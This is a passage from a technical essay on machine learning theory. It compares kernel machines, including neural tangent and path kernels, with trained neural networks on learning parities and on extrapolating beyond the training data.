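The two groups disagree about what happens later in training. Fort and colleagues describe a short chaotic phase followed by slow, steady change, whereas Vyas and colleagues found settings where the kernel's performance kept improving at a constant rate through most of training. Vyas and colleagues also took kernels from networks trained on a fixed number of images and trained them on increasing amounts of data. The kernels' error still fell more slowly than the network's.

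More recent experiments have found other mismatches. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and updated its NTK to match, but the network's error and the kernel's error did not change in the same way. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) studied a fully connected network of width 2,000. Its kernel was stable at the start, as the theory predicts, but drifted away during training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, so it has no minimum near the starting weights, whereas squared error, which most of the theory assumes, does.

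### Domingos's formula

If the kernel changes, one can still add up its effects over the whole of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, did this for any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights. Let the steps become infinitesimally small, write Kₜ for the tangent kernel at training time t, and write L′ᵢ(t) for the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the output. (For half the squared error, this slope is just f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.) The one-step result, summed over the training set, becomes

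df(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Integrating from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This already expresses the trained network as its starting output plus one contribution from each training example. To put it in the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated over training,

P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

and then multiplies and divides each contribution by it:

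f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ)

Here b is f₀(x), and aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ(t) over training, weighted by the tangent kernel at each moment.

Domingos concludes that a deep network in effect stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. He takes this as a reason to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations of data. He also thinks it explains why a network's performance can degrade rapidly as an input moves away from the nearest training example, and he cites an early paper on adversarial examples for this brittleness. This explanation is close to part of the common-cause claim.

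### Why "approximately a kernel machine" is contested

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one weight for all test inputs. In Domingos's formula, both aᵢ and b depend on the test input x, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof.

The difference matters even with a single training example. Suppose training has two halves, each of length 1, and −L′ is 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. The kernel value between the training example and test input u is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, while for test input v it is 0 and then 1. The path kernel is 1 for both inputs, so an ordinary kernel machine would treat them identically. But the example's weight is 1 for u and 0.2 for v, so the example moves the output five times as far at u as at v.

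Domingos notes that moving the loss derivatives inside the integral avoids variable weights by making every aᵢ equal to −1. But the resulting function is no longer a kernel in the usual sense, because it includes the loss derivative for only one of its two inputs, so swapping the inputs changes its value.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the variable weights hard to interpret and prefer to stop the derivation before the multiplication and division. They point out that the derivation shows the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment. They also prove a version for finite steps, with an error bound that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. In one of their own experiments, that sum is 1 (10,000 steps of 0.01), so the bound guarantees little.

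The path kernel also depends on the training labels, which is a more serious problem for any argument about locality. The labels determine the errors, the errors change the weights, and the weights determine the gradients. Theorems about fixed kernels, including the parity bounds, therefore don't cover the path kernel, and no such bound could hold for every kernel that is allowed to depend on the labels. If g(x) is the correct answer, +1 or −1, then K(x, x') = g(x)g(x') is a valid kernel, and a machine that uses it gets every input right after one training example. Nobody could write this kernel down without knowing the answers, but training might move a network's kernel part of the way towards it. Domingos's formula applies however far the kernel moves, so it doesn't determine how many examples a network needs.

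### Close in gradients, far apart in pixels

Even if we accept the name, the path kernel is not local in the sense that matters for the snout example or for parity. It compares gradients, so two inputs count as similar if changing the weights would affect their outputs in the same way. Two inputs can therefore be close under the kernel but far apart in pixels or words, or the reverse.

Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave. The model is f(x) = A sin(ωx + φ), and its trainable weights are the height A, frequency ω and phase φ. At a peak, a small change in frequency or phase has no first-order effect on the output, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0) at every peak, however distant. A step that raises one peak therefore raises them all by the same amount and lowers every trough by that amount. This happens because the model is itself a sine wave. A general-purpose network would have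 to acquire the same alignment of gradients through training.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) reports such changes in small networks. One network was trained to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance included both classes, but as training went on, the 100 nearest by gradient came mostly from the point's own class. Another network learned a square wave, and inputs just either side of a jump, though close in value, ended up far apart in gradient. With 100 photographs or handwritten digits from ten classes, gradient similarities showed no clear pattern at the start of training but were grouped by class by the end.

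Courtois and colleagues show that if a network's last layer is linear, its output is a weighted sum of entries in its own gradient. So if the network classifies its training set perfectly, a flat boundary in gradient space must separate the classes. Finding such a boundary, as both groups did, confirms that the network has learned its task but isn't independent evidence of how.

Gradient similarity could serve as the distance measure the common-cause claim requires, since we can compute it without knowing the correct answer for the new input. The claim then predicts that networks fail on inputs whose gradients align poorly with those of the relevant training examples.

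### Digits the network had not seen

Guo and colleagues also extended Domingos's formula to training methods used in practice. For stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a small random batch of examples, they prove that the formula holds on average over the random batches, up to an error proportional to the step size. The same is true of two common variants. For Adam, another popular method, the error is proportional to the square root of the step size. These results apply to the average over many training runs, not to any single network.

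The proofs also assume that the output varies smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. The argument works between kinks, but training may cross them repeatedly. The networks Guo and colleagues describe for their image experiments use ReLU, so those experiments illustrate the idea, but the theorem does not cover them.

In the best known of these settings, handwritten digits, the network was trained only on 0 to 4. A two-dimensional map of its gradients for all ten digits showed separate clusters for 0 to 4, but 5 to 9 remained entangled. Even 7, which looks rather like 1, had no cluster of its own. The evidence is a picture with no numerical score, and the entanglement is unsurprising because the network wasn't trained to tell 5 to 9 apart. The map also doesn't establish that the new digits are far from the old ones, as locality would require.

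Two further tests address that more directly. In the first, a network trained on all ten handwritten digits classified ten printed images of each digit. It did poorly on 6, 7 and 9 and relatively well on the rest. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten gradients aligned better. In the second, the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to every digit. These results fit the gradient version of the claim, although 100 printed images is a small sample.

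Guo and colleagues show how a unit can stay untrained in a ReLU network of six units that learns y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If one unit switches on only above 2, its gradient is zero for every training input, so training never adjusts it. For inputs above 2, the unit adds its untrained contribution to the output. The test error stayed higher in this network than in one whose units all switched on within the training range.

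### Learning a rule or interpolating

Courtois and colleagues report training a network with only 771 weights on 64-bit strings containing exactly two ones. The task was to classify each string by whether its central position lay between the ones. After training on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible strings, the network classified all 2,016 correctly, including those it had not seen.

A kernel machine couldn't do this if its kernel depended only on distance. An unseen string shares either one of its ones or none with any training string, so the kernel takes only two values. The score of an unseen string with ones at positions j and k is therefore a constant plus uⱼ + uₖ, where each position has its own number u. Suppose the strings with ones at (10, 20), (40, 50), (10, 40) and (20, 50) are all unseen. The scores of the first two have the same sum as the scores of the last two, because both sums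 equal twice the constant plus u₁₀ + u₂₀ + u₄₀ + u₅₀. But the first two strings each have both ones on the same side of the centre and should score below zero, while the last two have a one on each side and should score above zero. The machine must therefore get at least one of the four wrong. About half the strings are unseen, so there are thousands of such sets of four.

The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network has the same weakness, since it depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. (The network's random initial output adds another term, but this could help only by chance.) Training must therefore have changed the small network's kernel in a way that mattered. The change was hard to see, however, because the strings with the most similar gradients were those that shared one position.

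Other results look more like interpolation. Courtois and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 10,000 outlines of irregular shapes to fill in the interior. It reached 99.8% overlap with the correct answer and also worked on some confusing new shapes, but the overlap was only 51% on a much more complicated one. The network evidently hadn't learned the simple rule that solves the task perfectly, which is to move along each row of pixels and switch between outside and inside at every crossing of the outline. Courtois and colleagues take the failure as support for Domingos, but any learner would also fail on some shapes if it had found a different rule that was good enough for the training shapes.

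They then designed a network that could represent the crossing rule for a single row of 128 pixels. Versions with at least eight channels per layer learned the rule from rows with 10 crossings and made almost no errors on rows with 20. When one of the filters was enlarged, training didn't reach the solution. With extra layers, the network found an approximate solution, with an error of about 0.001 on rows with 10 crossings and 0.01 on rows with 20. All these networks were trained with variants of gradient descent, so a formula that describes gradient descent in general can't explain why one network extrapolated and another didn't.

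These tests involved much smaller networks than the ones people use in practice. Courtois and colleagues could not compute the kernel for the shape-filling network, and the networks whose kernels they did examine had fewer than 1,000 weights. For a model with a billion weights, the gradient for one example is a list of a billion numbers, and the path kernel requires such a list for every training example at every step.

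## What fixed kernels cannot learn cheaply and trained networks can

Choosing a kernel before seeing the labels is enough to make it need far too many examples, even if the kernel isn't local. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and doesn't use the distance between inputs.

### Counting dimensions

If we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. A string of d bits has 2^d parities, one for each subset of the bits, including the empty set, whose parity is always +1. Of these, C(d, k) = d!/(k!(d−k)!) depend on exactly k bits.

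Any two different parities are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over all strings. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ equals x₁x₃, because x₂² is always 1. This product is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half. So a learner that guesses x₁x₂ when the true parity is x₂x₃ is right on exactly half of all strings, even though one of its two bits is correct.

A kernel machine trained on n examples outputs Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of n functions of x. The labels affect only the weights, so every function the machine can produce lies in a space W of at most n dimensions, which is determined by the training inputs. Hsu (2025) uses this to bound the number of examples in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*. The notation ⟨u, φ⟩ means the average of u(x)φ(x) over all strings x.

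1. Choose functions u₁ to u_r, with r ≤ n, that span W, are orthogonal to one another and each have an average square of 1.
2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best approximation in W to a parity φ has a mean squared error of 1 − Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, φ⟩².
3. Over N possible target parities, the average error is therefore 1 − (1/N) Σⱼ Σ_φ ⟨uⱼ, φ⟩².
4. Because the parities are orthogonal, the squared overlaps of a single uⱼ with all of them add up to at most 1. The average error is therefore at least 1 − r/N, and so at least 1 − n/N.

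To guarantee an expected squared error of at most ε on every target, a kernel machine thus needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)N

where N is 2^d for the set of all parities and C(d, k) for those that depend on k bits. (A bias term adds one dimension, which lowers the requirement by one example.)

Suppose that 3 bits out of 50 determine the label, and nobody knows which 3. There are 19,600 candidate sets, so with ε = 0.1, a kernel machine needs at least 17,640 examples. Identifying one candidate takes only log₂ 19,600 ≈ 14.3 bits of information, though, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A program that checked every candidate against 21 random examples would therefore find the right one with probability above 99%.

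The bound holds even if the learner picks the training inputs, as long as it picks them before seeing any labels. Suppose it picks the 50 strings that contain a single 1. Each label is −1 if that bit counts and +1 if it doesn't, so the 50 labels show exactly which bits count. A kernel machine trained on these examples still has an average error of at least 1 − 50/19,600, or about 0.997, compared with 1 for a machine that always outputs zero.

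This result has two limits. First, it concerns an average over targets, so a particular kernel can still work very well for a particular parity. For example, someone who suspected that bits 4, 17 and 31 mattered could choose a kernel that compares only those bits. Second, it concerns squared error, while a classifier only has to get the sign right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) gives a version for the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. In that version, the number of fixed features multiplied by the squared size of the weights must grow in proportion to C(d, k), so fewer features could in principle suffice if the weights were very large.

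### Why rotation-invariant kernels favour low degrees

The dimension bound is useless for the parity of all d bits, because there is only one such function, so N = 1 and the bound requires only one example. The earlier theorem that requires 2^(d−1) centres does cover this function, but only for Gaussian kernels. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to every rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one whose value stays the same if we rotate both inputs in the same way. These include the Gaussian kernel, the linear kernel and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a fully connected network.

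All strings of n +1s and −1s have the same Euclidean norm, so on these strings a rotation-invariant kernel depends only on how many bits differ between two inputs. It can't treat bit 4 differently from bit 17, so all parities of the same degree (the number of bits they depend on) are equally hard for it to learn.

Simon and colleagues define the learnability of a function as the average product of its value and the prediction of a model trained on it. For a parity, this ranges from 0 to 1. They prove that in kernel regression on n examples of d bits, the learnabilities of all 2^d parities add up to exactly n, or to less if the regression also penalises large weights. The C(d, k) parities of degree k all have the same learnability, so it can be at most n/C(d, k). With 1,000 examples of 50 bits, that limit is 0.051 for a three-bit parity. The squared error is at least (1 − learnability)², which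 here is 0.90.

The kernel's eigenvalues determine how it divides up the n units. If we average K(x, x')φ(x') over all strings x', the result is the parity φ(x) again, multiplied by a number λ, its eigenvalue. The Gaussian kernel is easy to work out. With 0s and 1s as inputs, its value is γ^h for two strings that differ in h bits, where γ = exp(−1/2σ²). This is a product of one factor per bit, so the average is too, and a parity of degree k has the eigenvalue

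λₖ = ((1 − γ)/2)^k × ((1 + γ)/2)^(d−k)

Each additional bit multiplies the eigenvalue by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This factor is 0.24 for a kernel of width σ = 1 and 0.03 for σ = 3, so wider kernels have a stronger bias towards low degrees. For a very narrow kernel the factor is close to 1, and the machine has almost no such bias because it does little more than memorise the training strings.

Simon and colleagues estimate learnability as λ/(λ + κ), where κ shrinks as the number of examples grows. The machine therefore learns single bits first, then pairs, then triples. Their derivation isn't rigorous, but the formula closely matched their experiments with kernel regression and with trained networks 500 units wide.

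For rotation-invariant kernels in general, a weaker ordering holds: eigenvalues never rise with degree among the odd degrees, or among the even ones. If d is odd, there are 2^(d−1) parities of odd degree, and the parity of all the bits has the smallest learnability among them. It therefore gets at most n/2^(d−1), and reaching an error of ε takes at least

n = 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε)

examples. For 15 bits and ε = 0.1, that is 11,203 of the 32,768 possible strings. Unlike the theorem about Gaussian centres, this bound allows for some error.

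A preference for low-degree functions is a kind of smoothness prior, since flipping one randomly chosen bit of a d-bit input changes a k-bit parity with probability k/d. But a kernel can have this preference without its value falling with distance. The kernel (1 + x·x')² isn't local, yet it can't represent a three-bit parity because it can produce only weighted sums of products of up to two bits.

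### Convolutional kernels

Even a fixed kernel can do much better if it suits the task. For example, a kernel can compare two strings window by window, using windows of q neighbouring bits, and add up the results. This is the kernel counterpart of a convolutional network with small filters and one hidden layer. Such a kernel can produce only sums of functions that each depend on a single window.

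For 50 bits and windows of 5, there are 752 parities whose bits fit inside a window, counting the constant, so the machine's functions lie in a space of 752 dimensions instead of 2^50. Any target in that space is determined once the training inputs are varied enough to fix its 752 coefficients. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the length of the string but roughly doubles with each extra bit in the window.

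If the kernel compares every window of one string with every window of the other, position stops mattering too. The kernel machine can then assign a score to each possible pattern in a window and add up the scores, so a window of 5 bits gives at most 2^5 = 32 dimensions for a string of any length. The number of training examples needed therefore depends on the size of the window and not on the size of the input.

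A kernel machine with small filters needs fewer examples because the filters rule out most functions in advance. It also can't learn anything that doesn't fit in a filter's window. For example, the parity of bits 1, 20 and 40 is orthogonal to every function the machine can produce, so no amount of data would help. Whoever chooses the filters has to know that they don't rule out the right function.

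### How gradient descent finds the relevant bits

A network doesn't have to be told which bits matter. Barak and colleagues explain how a single gradient step can reveal them.

When a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is trained to make its output agree with a k-bit parity y, the initial gradient for weight i is, up to its sign, the average of y·xᵢ over the strings that switch the unit on. The unit is on when the sum of its inputs is positive, which for an odd number of bits means that most of them are +1.

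If bit i is one of the k relevant bits, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates better with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get larger gradients. The exact values for 51 bits follow from a standard formula for the majority function:

| Relevant bits | Gradient size, relevant weight | Gradient size, other weight | Examples at which noise equals the relevant gradient |
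|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |

A network can only estimate these averages. The last column gives the number of examples at which the typical error falls to the size of the relevant gradient. Finding the right weights reliably takes considerably more examples.

A layer of units can compute a parity even though no single unit can. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) describes how, in a similar setting, some units respond almost entirely to the sum of the relevant bits after the first step, each with its own slope. A parity depends only on this sum, which takes just k + 1 values, so the next layer can produce the right answer at each value by weighting the units suitably. Finding those weights is much easier than the original problem, and ordinary gradient descent can do it.

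Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn any parity of an even number k of bits this way, with a width that depends on k but not on d. The proof requires particular starting weights and very large batches, on the order of d^k log d examples. Neither was necessary in their experiments. They trained 15 kinds of network on 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on test samples in at least a fifth of the runs.

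The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the relevant weights had been growing steadily during the plateau. The timing also doesn't fit a random search, which would sometimes succeed early. None of the million runs timed on one problem did.

Such a network has learned features that no equally small fixed kernel could provide, but it didn't need fewer training examples than a kernel machine would. With 4 relevant bits out of 51, a kernel machine needs at least 224,910 examples to reach an error of 0.1, and the single unit in the table needs more than that.

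### Trading width for data

A wide network can also learn from fewer examples. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023), each unit starts with s randomly chosen weights at 1 and the rest at 0. If s is 9, about one unit in 2,000 includes all 4 relevant bits, so a network with 20,000 units would have about ten of them. Each takes a majority vote over 9 bits instead of 51, which makes its relevant gradients 17 times as large. The noise then shrinks to the size of those gradients after about 1,300 examples instead of 380,000.

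Edelman and colleagues prove that with s fixed and a width on the order of d^k, a trained network can learn from around d² log d examples for any even number k of relevant bits, although the constant depends on k. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d^k examples, however wide the network that defines it. For 4 relevant bits, training the network therefore reduces the number of examples needed from roughly d⁴ to roughly d².

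They also did about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and with less data, including with conventional starting weights. In these runs, unlike in the NTK limit, the weights still move far enough to learn features, so extra units give the network more chances to find the right bits. This result is therefore compatible with the finding that widening a network can move it towards its NTK and worsen its error.

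Daniely and Malach prove an even larger gap by changing the inputs. In half of their examples, all the relevant bits are equal, and because the number of relevant bits is odd, the label equals each of them. Over all the examples, every relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and every other bit has none. The first gradient step reflects this difference. The number of units their network needs grows only as a power of k, while with a fixed set of features, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k.

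This set-up makes the relevant bits easy to find, since computing 50 correlations is enough to identify them. Fixed features fail even with this obvious hint about which inputs matter, which makes their failure more telling. The theorem also requires d to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of k.

### Staircases and leaps

Some functions contain such hints within themselves, even when all strings are equally likely. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

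h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either h₁ or h₂. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn h₁ from that few.

The network learns h₂ in steps. The term z₁ correlates directly with the output, so the network learns bit 1 first. Once it has a unit that responds to z₁, learning z₂ from the term z₁z₂ is about as easy as learning a single bit, and the same then applies to z₃. The network cannot learn h₁ this way because no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the output.

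Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. Abbe and colleagues call the function a merged staircase if we can order its parities so that each adds at most one new bit. They prove that only merged staircases can be learned from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input bits, and that nearly all of them can. The exceptions are functions whose coefficients have a special symmetry.

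Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalise this to the leap, the largest number of new bits that any parity adds when the parities are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap of h₂ is 1 and that of h₁ is 3. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ it is 2, since the second term adds two bits at once. They conjecture that a network trained on each example only once needs about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Adding a halfway term can therefore greatly reduce the number of steps. A parity of 8 bits would take about d⁷ steps, but if the target also contains the parity of the first four, the leap is 4 and training would take about d³.

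In one experiment, the target was a sum of parities of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits out of 100, where each set contained the one before it. The network's error fell in steps, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits. The general conjecture is unproven, but the paper proves a version for Gaussian inputs and certain target functions, using a modified procedure that trains the layers one at a time.

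The leap depends on whether the target has simpler parts that gradient descent can find first, not on how close a new string is to the training strings. Two functions of the same degree can therefore differ enormously in how hard they are for a network to learn, even though they are about equally hard for a fixed kernel.

### Where gradient descent fails too

Gradient descent is also limited, because it learns only from averages over examples, and a finite sample gives each average with some error τ. Computer scientists study this restriction using the statistical-query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples and can only request averages, each correct to within a tolerance. Because parities are orthogonal, an average that would identify one parity as the target has nearly the same value when the target is any other parity.

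Edelman and colleagues express the limit as a trade-off. If a network has p weights and trains for T steps, it can learn every k-bit parity with probability δ only if

pT/(τ²δ) > ½ C(d, k)

An error of τ corresponds to roughly 1/τ² examples, so this is a lower bound on the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples. For 3 bits out of 50, the bound is only 9,800, which almost any network exceeds. For 50 bits out of 100, it is about 5 × 10²⁸, so even a network with a billion weights trained for a million steps would need around 50 trillion examples. The theorem assumes worst-case gradient errors, so an actual training run might do somewhat better.

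The same problem is easy for an algorithm that looks at individual examples. With bits written as 0 and 1 again and arithmetic modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0), a parity is a sum s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d, where sᵢ is 1 if bit i counts. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ. Suppose that 110 has odd parity, 011 has even parity and 001 has odd parity:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₃ = 1

So s₃ = 1, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, meaning the second and third bits count. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving such equations, takes about d³ operations for d bits. It needs d independent equations, and d + 10 random strings provide them more than 99.9% of the time. For 100 bits, 110 examples are therefore enough, whichever bits count.

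The method depends on every label being correct, because a single wrong label can change the whole solution. Barak and colleagues note that when labels contain random errors, researchers believe every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. Gradient descent copes with noise better but can't take full advantage of exact labels. Abbe and colleagues point out that unusual network architectures trained by gradient descent can imitate essentially any efficient algorithm, so the limit applies to ordinary networks and to training with noise.

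The statistical-query bound concerns parities over an unknown subset of bits. If all d bits count, there is only one candidate function, so the bound does not rule out learning it. Ordinary networks can still fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reports that a network with three hidden layers of 128 units did not learn parity on images of 169 squares, each black or white at random. A learner can fail to find a function even when it is the only candidate, because nothing directs gradient descent towards it.

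### Ten-bit parity from 127 examples

A preference for such functions can also come from earlier training. TabPFN is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on a huge number of artificial tables. To classify new data, it reads the labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave version 2 of the model 127 labelled ten-bit strings, about 12% of the 1,024 possible, and had it predict the parity of another. Averaged over all the strings, it was right more than 99% of the time.

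A Gaussian kernel machine with one common width would need at least 512 examples to label all ten-bit strings correctly. TabPFN's weights, like a kernel, are fixed before it receives the labels, but its layers process the labels together with the inputs, so the dimension bound doesn't apply.

The label depended on all ten bits, which makes the result less surprising. A learner that treats strings with the same number of ones alike has only 11 cases to learn, and the two rarest, no ones and ten ones, together make up 0.2% of the strings. McCarter didn't test whether the model could find a hidden subset of bits. With 127 examples, its accuracy rose between 7 and 9 bits but fell at 10, so it isn't clear how far the ability extends.

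The model behaved more locally on other tasks. McCarter found no sign that the original version could continue a periodic pattern along a line, and with one example per class in two dimensions, it behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Version 2 did worse than the original on these simple tests. The same family of models can therefore look local on one task and solve a highly varying function on another.

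### Parity with intermediate steps

Another way around the difficulty is to show the network the intermediate steps. The parity of 8 bits can be found by multiplying them in pairs, multiplying the four results in pairs, and multiplying the last two. This turns one problem with 8 unknown bits into seven problems with two unknowns each. With 100 bits to choose from, there are 186 billion sets of 8 but only 4,950 pairs.

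Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if it is trained on each intermediate result and given the correct earlier results at each step. Without intermediate results, gradient-based training with finite precision takes a very large number of updates. They also show that a transformer can learn from reasoning chains it generates itself if it has extra data for checking the steps.

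The number of examples needed to learn a step grows steeply with the number of values it combines. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) derives a sample size proportional to d^(2(r−1)) for a step that combines r values. Combining two at a time therefore takes on the order of d² examples, while skipping steps to combine four at once takes on the order of d⁶. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task where revealing one earlier answer reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length.

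The steps also have to come in a consistent order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports experiments with parities of 50 to 90 bits out of 100, far more than gradient descent could normally learn. The number of training examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on the number of relevant bits when every example worked through the bits in the same order, but grew almost in proportion to it when the order varied from example to example.

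The running products z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₂z₃ are the terms of the staircase function h₂, but the network receives them one at a time instead of summed in a single label. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable guarantee for the parity of all the bits with these intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them.

A network that has learned the steps may no longer have to write them out. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers, trained in log₂ k stages, can learn to carry out the steps inside its layers when k is a fixed fraction of d. Each stage needs a batch of slightly more than d² examples. Without intermediate supervision, no iterative method whose number of examples and queries is polynomial in d could do better than guessing.

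But intermediate labels reveal much of the answer. Whoever writes out the product of bits 4 and 17 already knows that those bits matter, so the network has an easier problem than a kernel machine that sees only final labels. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) gives the network slightly less help. Its transformer creates its own unlabeled intermediate values while the task grows from the parity of the first few bits to that of longer and longer strings. This worked substantially better than the same sequence of tasks without the intermediate values. Somebody must still arrange the tasks in a helpful order, and the theoretical analysis assumes that the network learns each stage perfectly before starting the next.

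## What classifiers output far from their training data

A model produces an output even when it has no training examples near the input, and that output depends on how the model is built. Suppose we train several models on values of sin(x) for x between −π and π, then look at their predictions outside that range.

Far from its training data, a Gaussian kernel machine returns to its bias, as it did for the 9 cm snout. For a machine trained on a sine wave that ends at x = π, the bias is close to 0, because the wave is as much above zero as below it. A ReLU network continues in a straight line. The wave's slope at π is −1, so a line with that slope reaches −4.7 by x = 5π/2, where the true value is 1. A network with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, soon levels off at a constant. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle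 and Osborne (2025) trained small networks on a sine wave from five random starts and found both the straight line for ReLU networks and the levelling off with layer normalisation.

None of these models continues the wave, and only the Gaussian machine behaves as locality would predict.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Along a ray from the origin, a first-layer unit max(0, w·x + b) switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, each unit outputs either zero or a value that changes at a constant rate, so a two-layer network's output also changes at a constant rate. A deeper network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Every ray eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the deeper network's output changes at a constant rate too.

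This argument doesn't rule out a network that follows the wave for a thousand periods first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network trained on squared error straightens out sooner. At a distance t along any ray, its slope differs from a constant by an amount proportional to 1/t. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and a straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for.)

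In this limit, the network is a kernel machine that uses the NTK. Its output doesn't return to its bias because the NTK of a ReLU network isn't local and grows as the new input gets larger. The straight line also depends on the input moving away from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) derives a quadratic curve for inputs near the origin when all the training data are very far from it.

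Smooth activation functions don't remove the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. A sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, has units that flatten out in only one direction. The outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions, because some of their units grow to the left and others to the right. One of these networks returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

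### When a network extrapolates correctly

Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the target is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their wide network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In principle, 2d examples are enough for d inputs if they include d perpendicular directions and their opposites. The error outside the training range was much larger when the training data held one input constant or kept some inputs positive.

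Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason accidental correlations cause trouble. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, the set contains no examples in the direction "camel on grass".

Networks can also extrapolate non-linear functions if the designer builds the non-linear part in. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths on a road map. A standard algorithm updates the distance to each town u by

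new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

A graph neural network has a similar structure, since it updates each node using its neighbours' values. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function. These networks worked on graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths not seen in training. Networks that took the sum instead did much worse on those graphs, though the difference was smaller on graphs similar to the training ones.

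The inputs can also supply the non-linear part. A network that predicted the motion of bodies under gravity failed on new masses and distances when it received the raw positions. It did better when researchers computed each pair's gravitational term in advance and included it in the input. The term added no information, but it left the network with only linear steps to learn.

Rocha and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Their best evidence is that a ReLU network learns |x| from a short interval around zero and extends it with almost no error. The network can also represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but if the training data include only three of them, it doesn't produce the rest. Their condition seems correct for being exactly right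 at any distance, but it is too strict for being useful, because their own GELU network followed x² fairly well for some way beyond the training range.

### High confidence far from the data

A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), where the sum runs over all the classes. The scores themselves are known as logits. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two logits:

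confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

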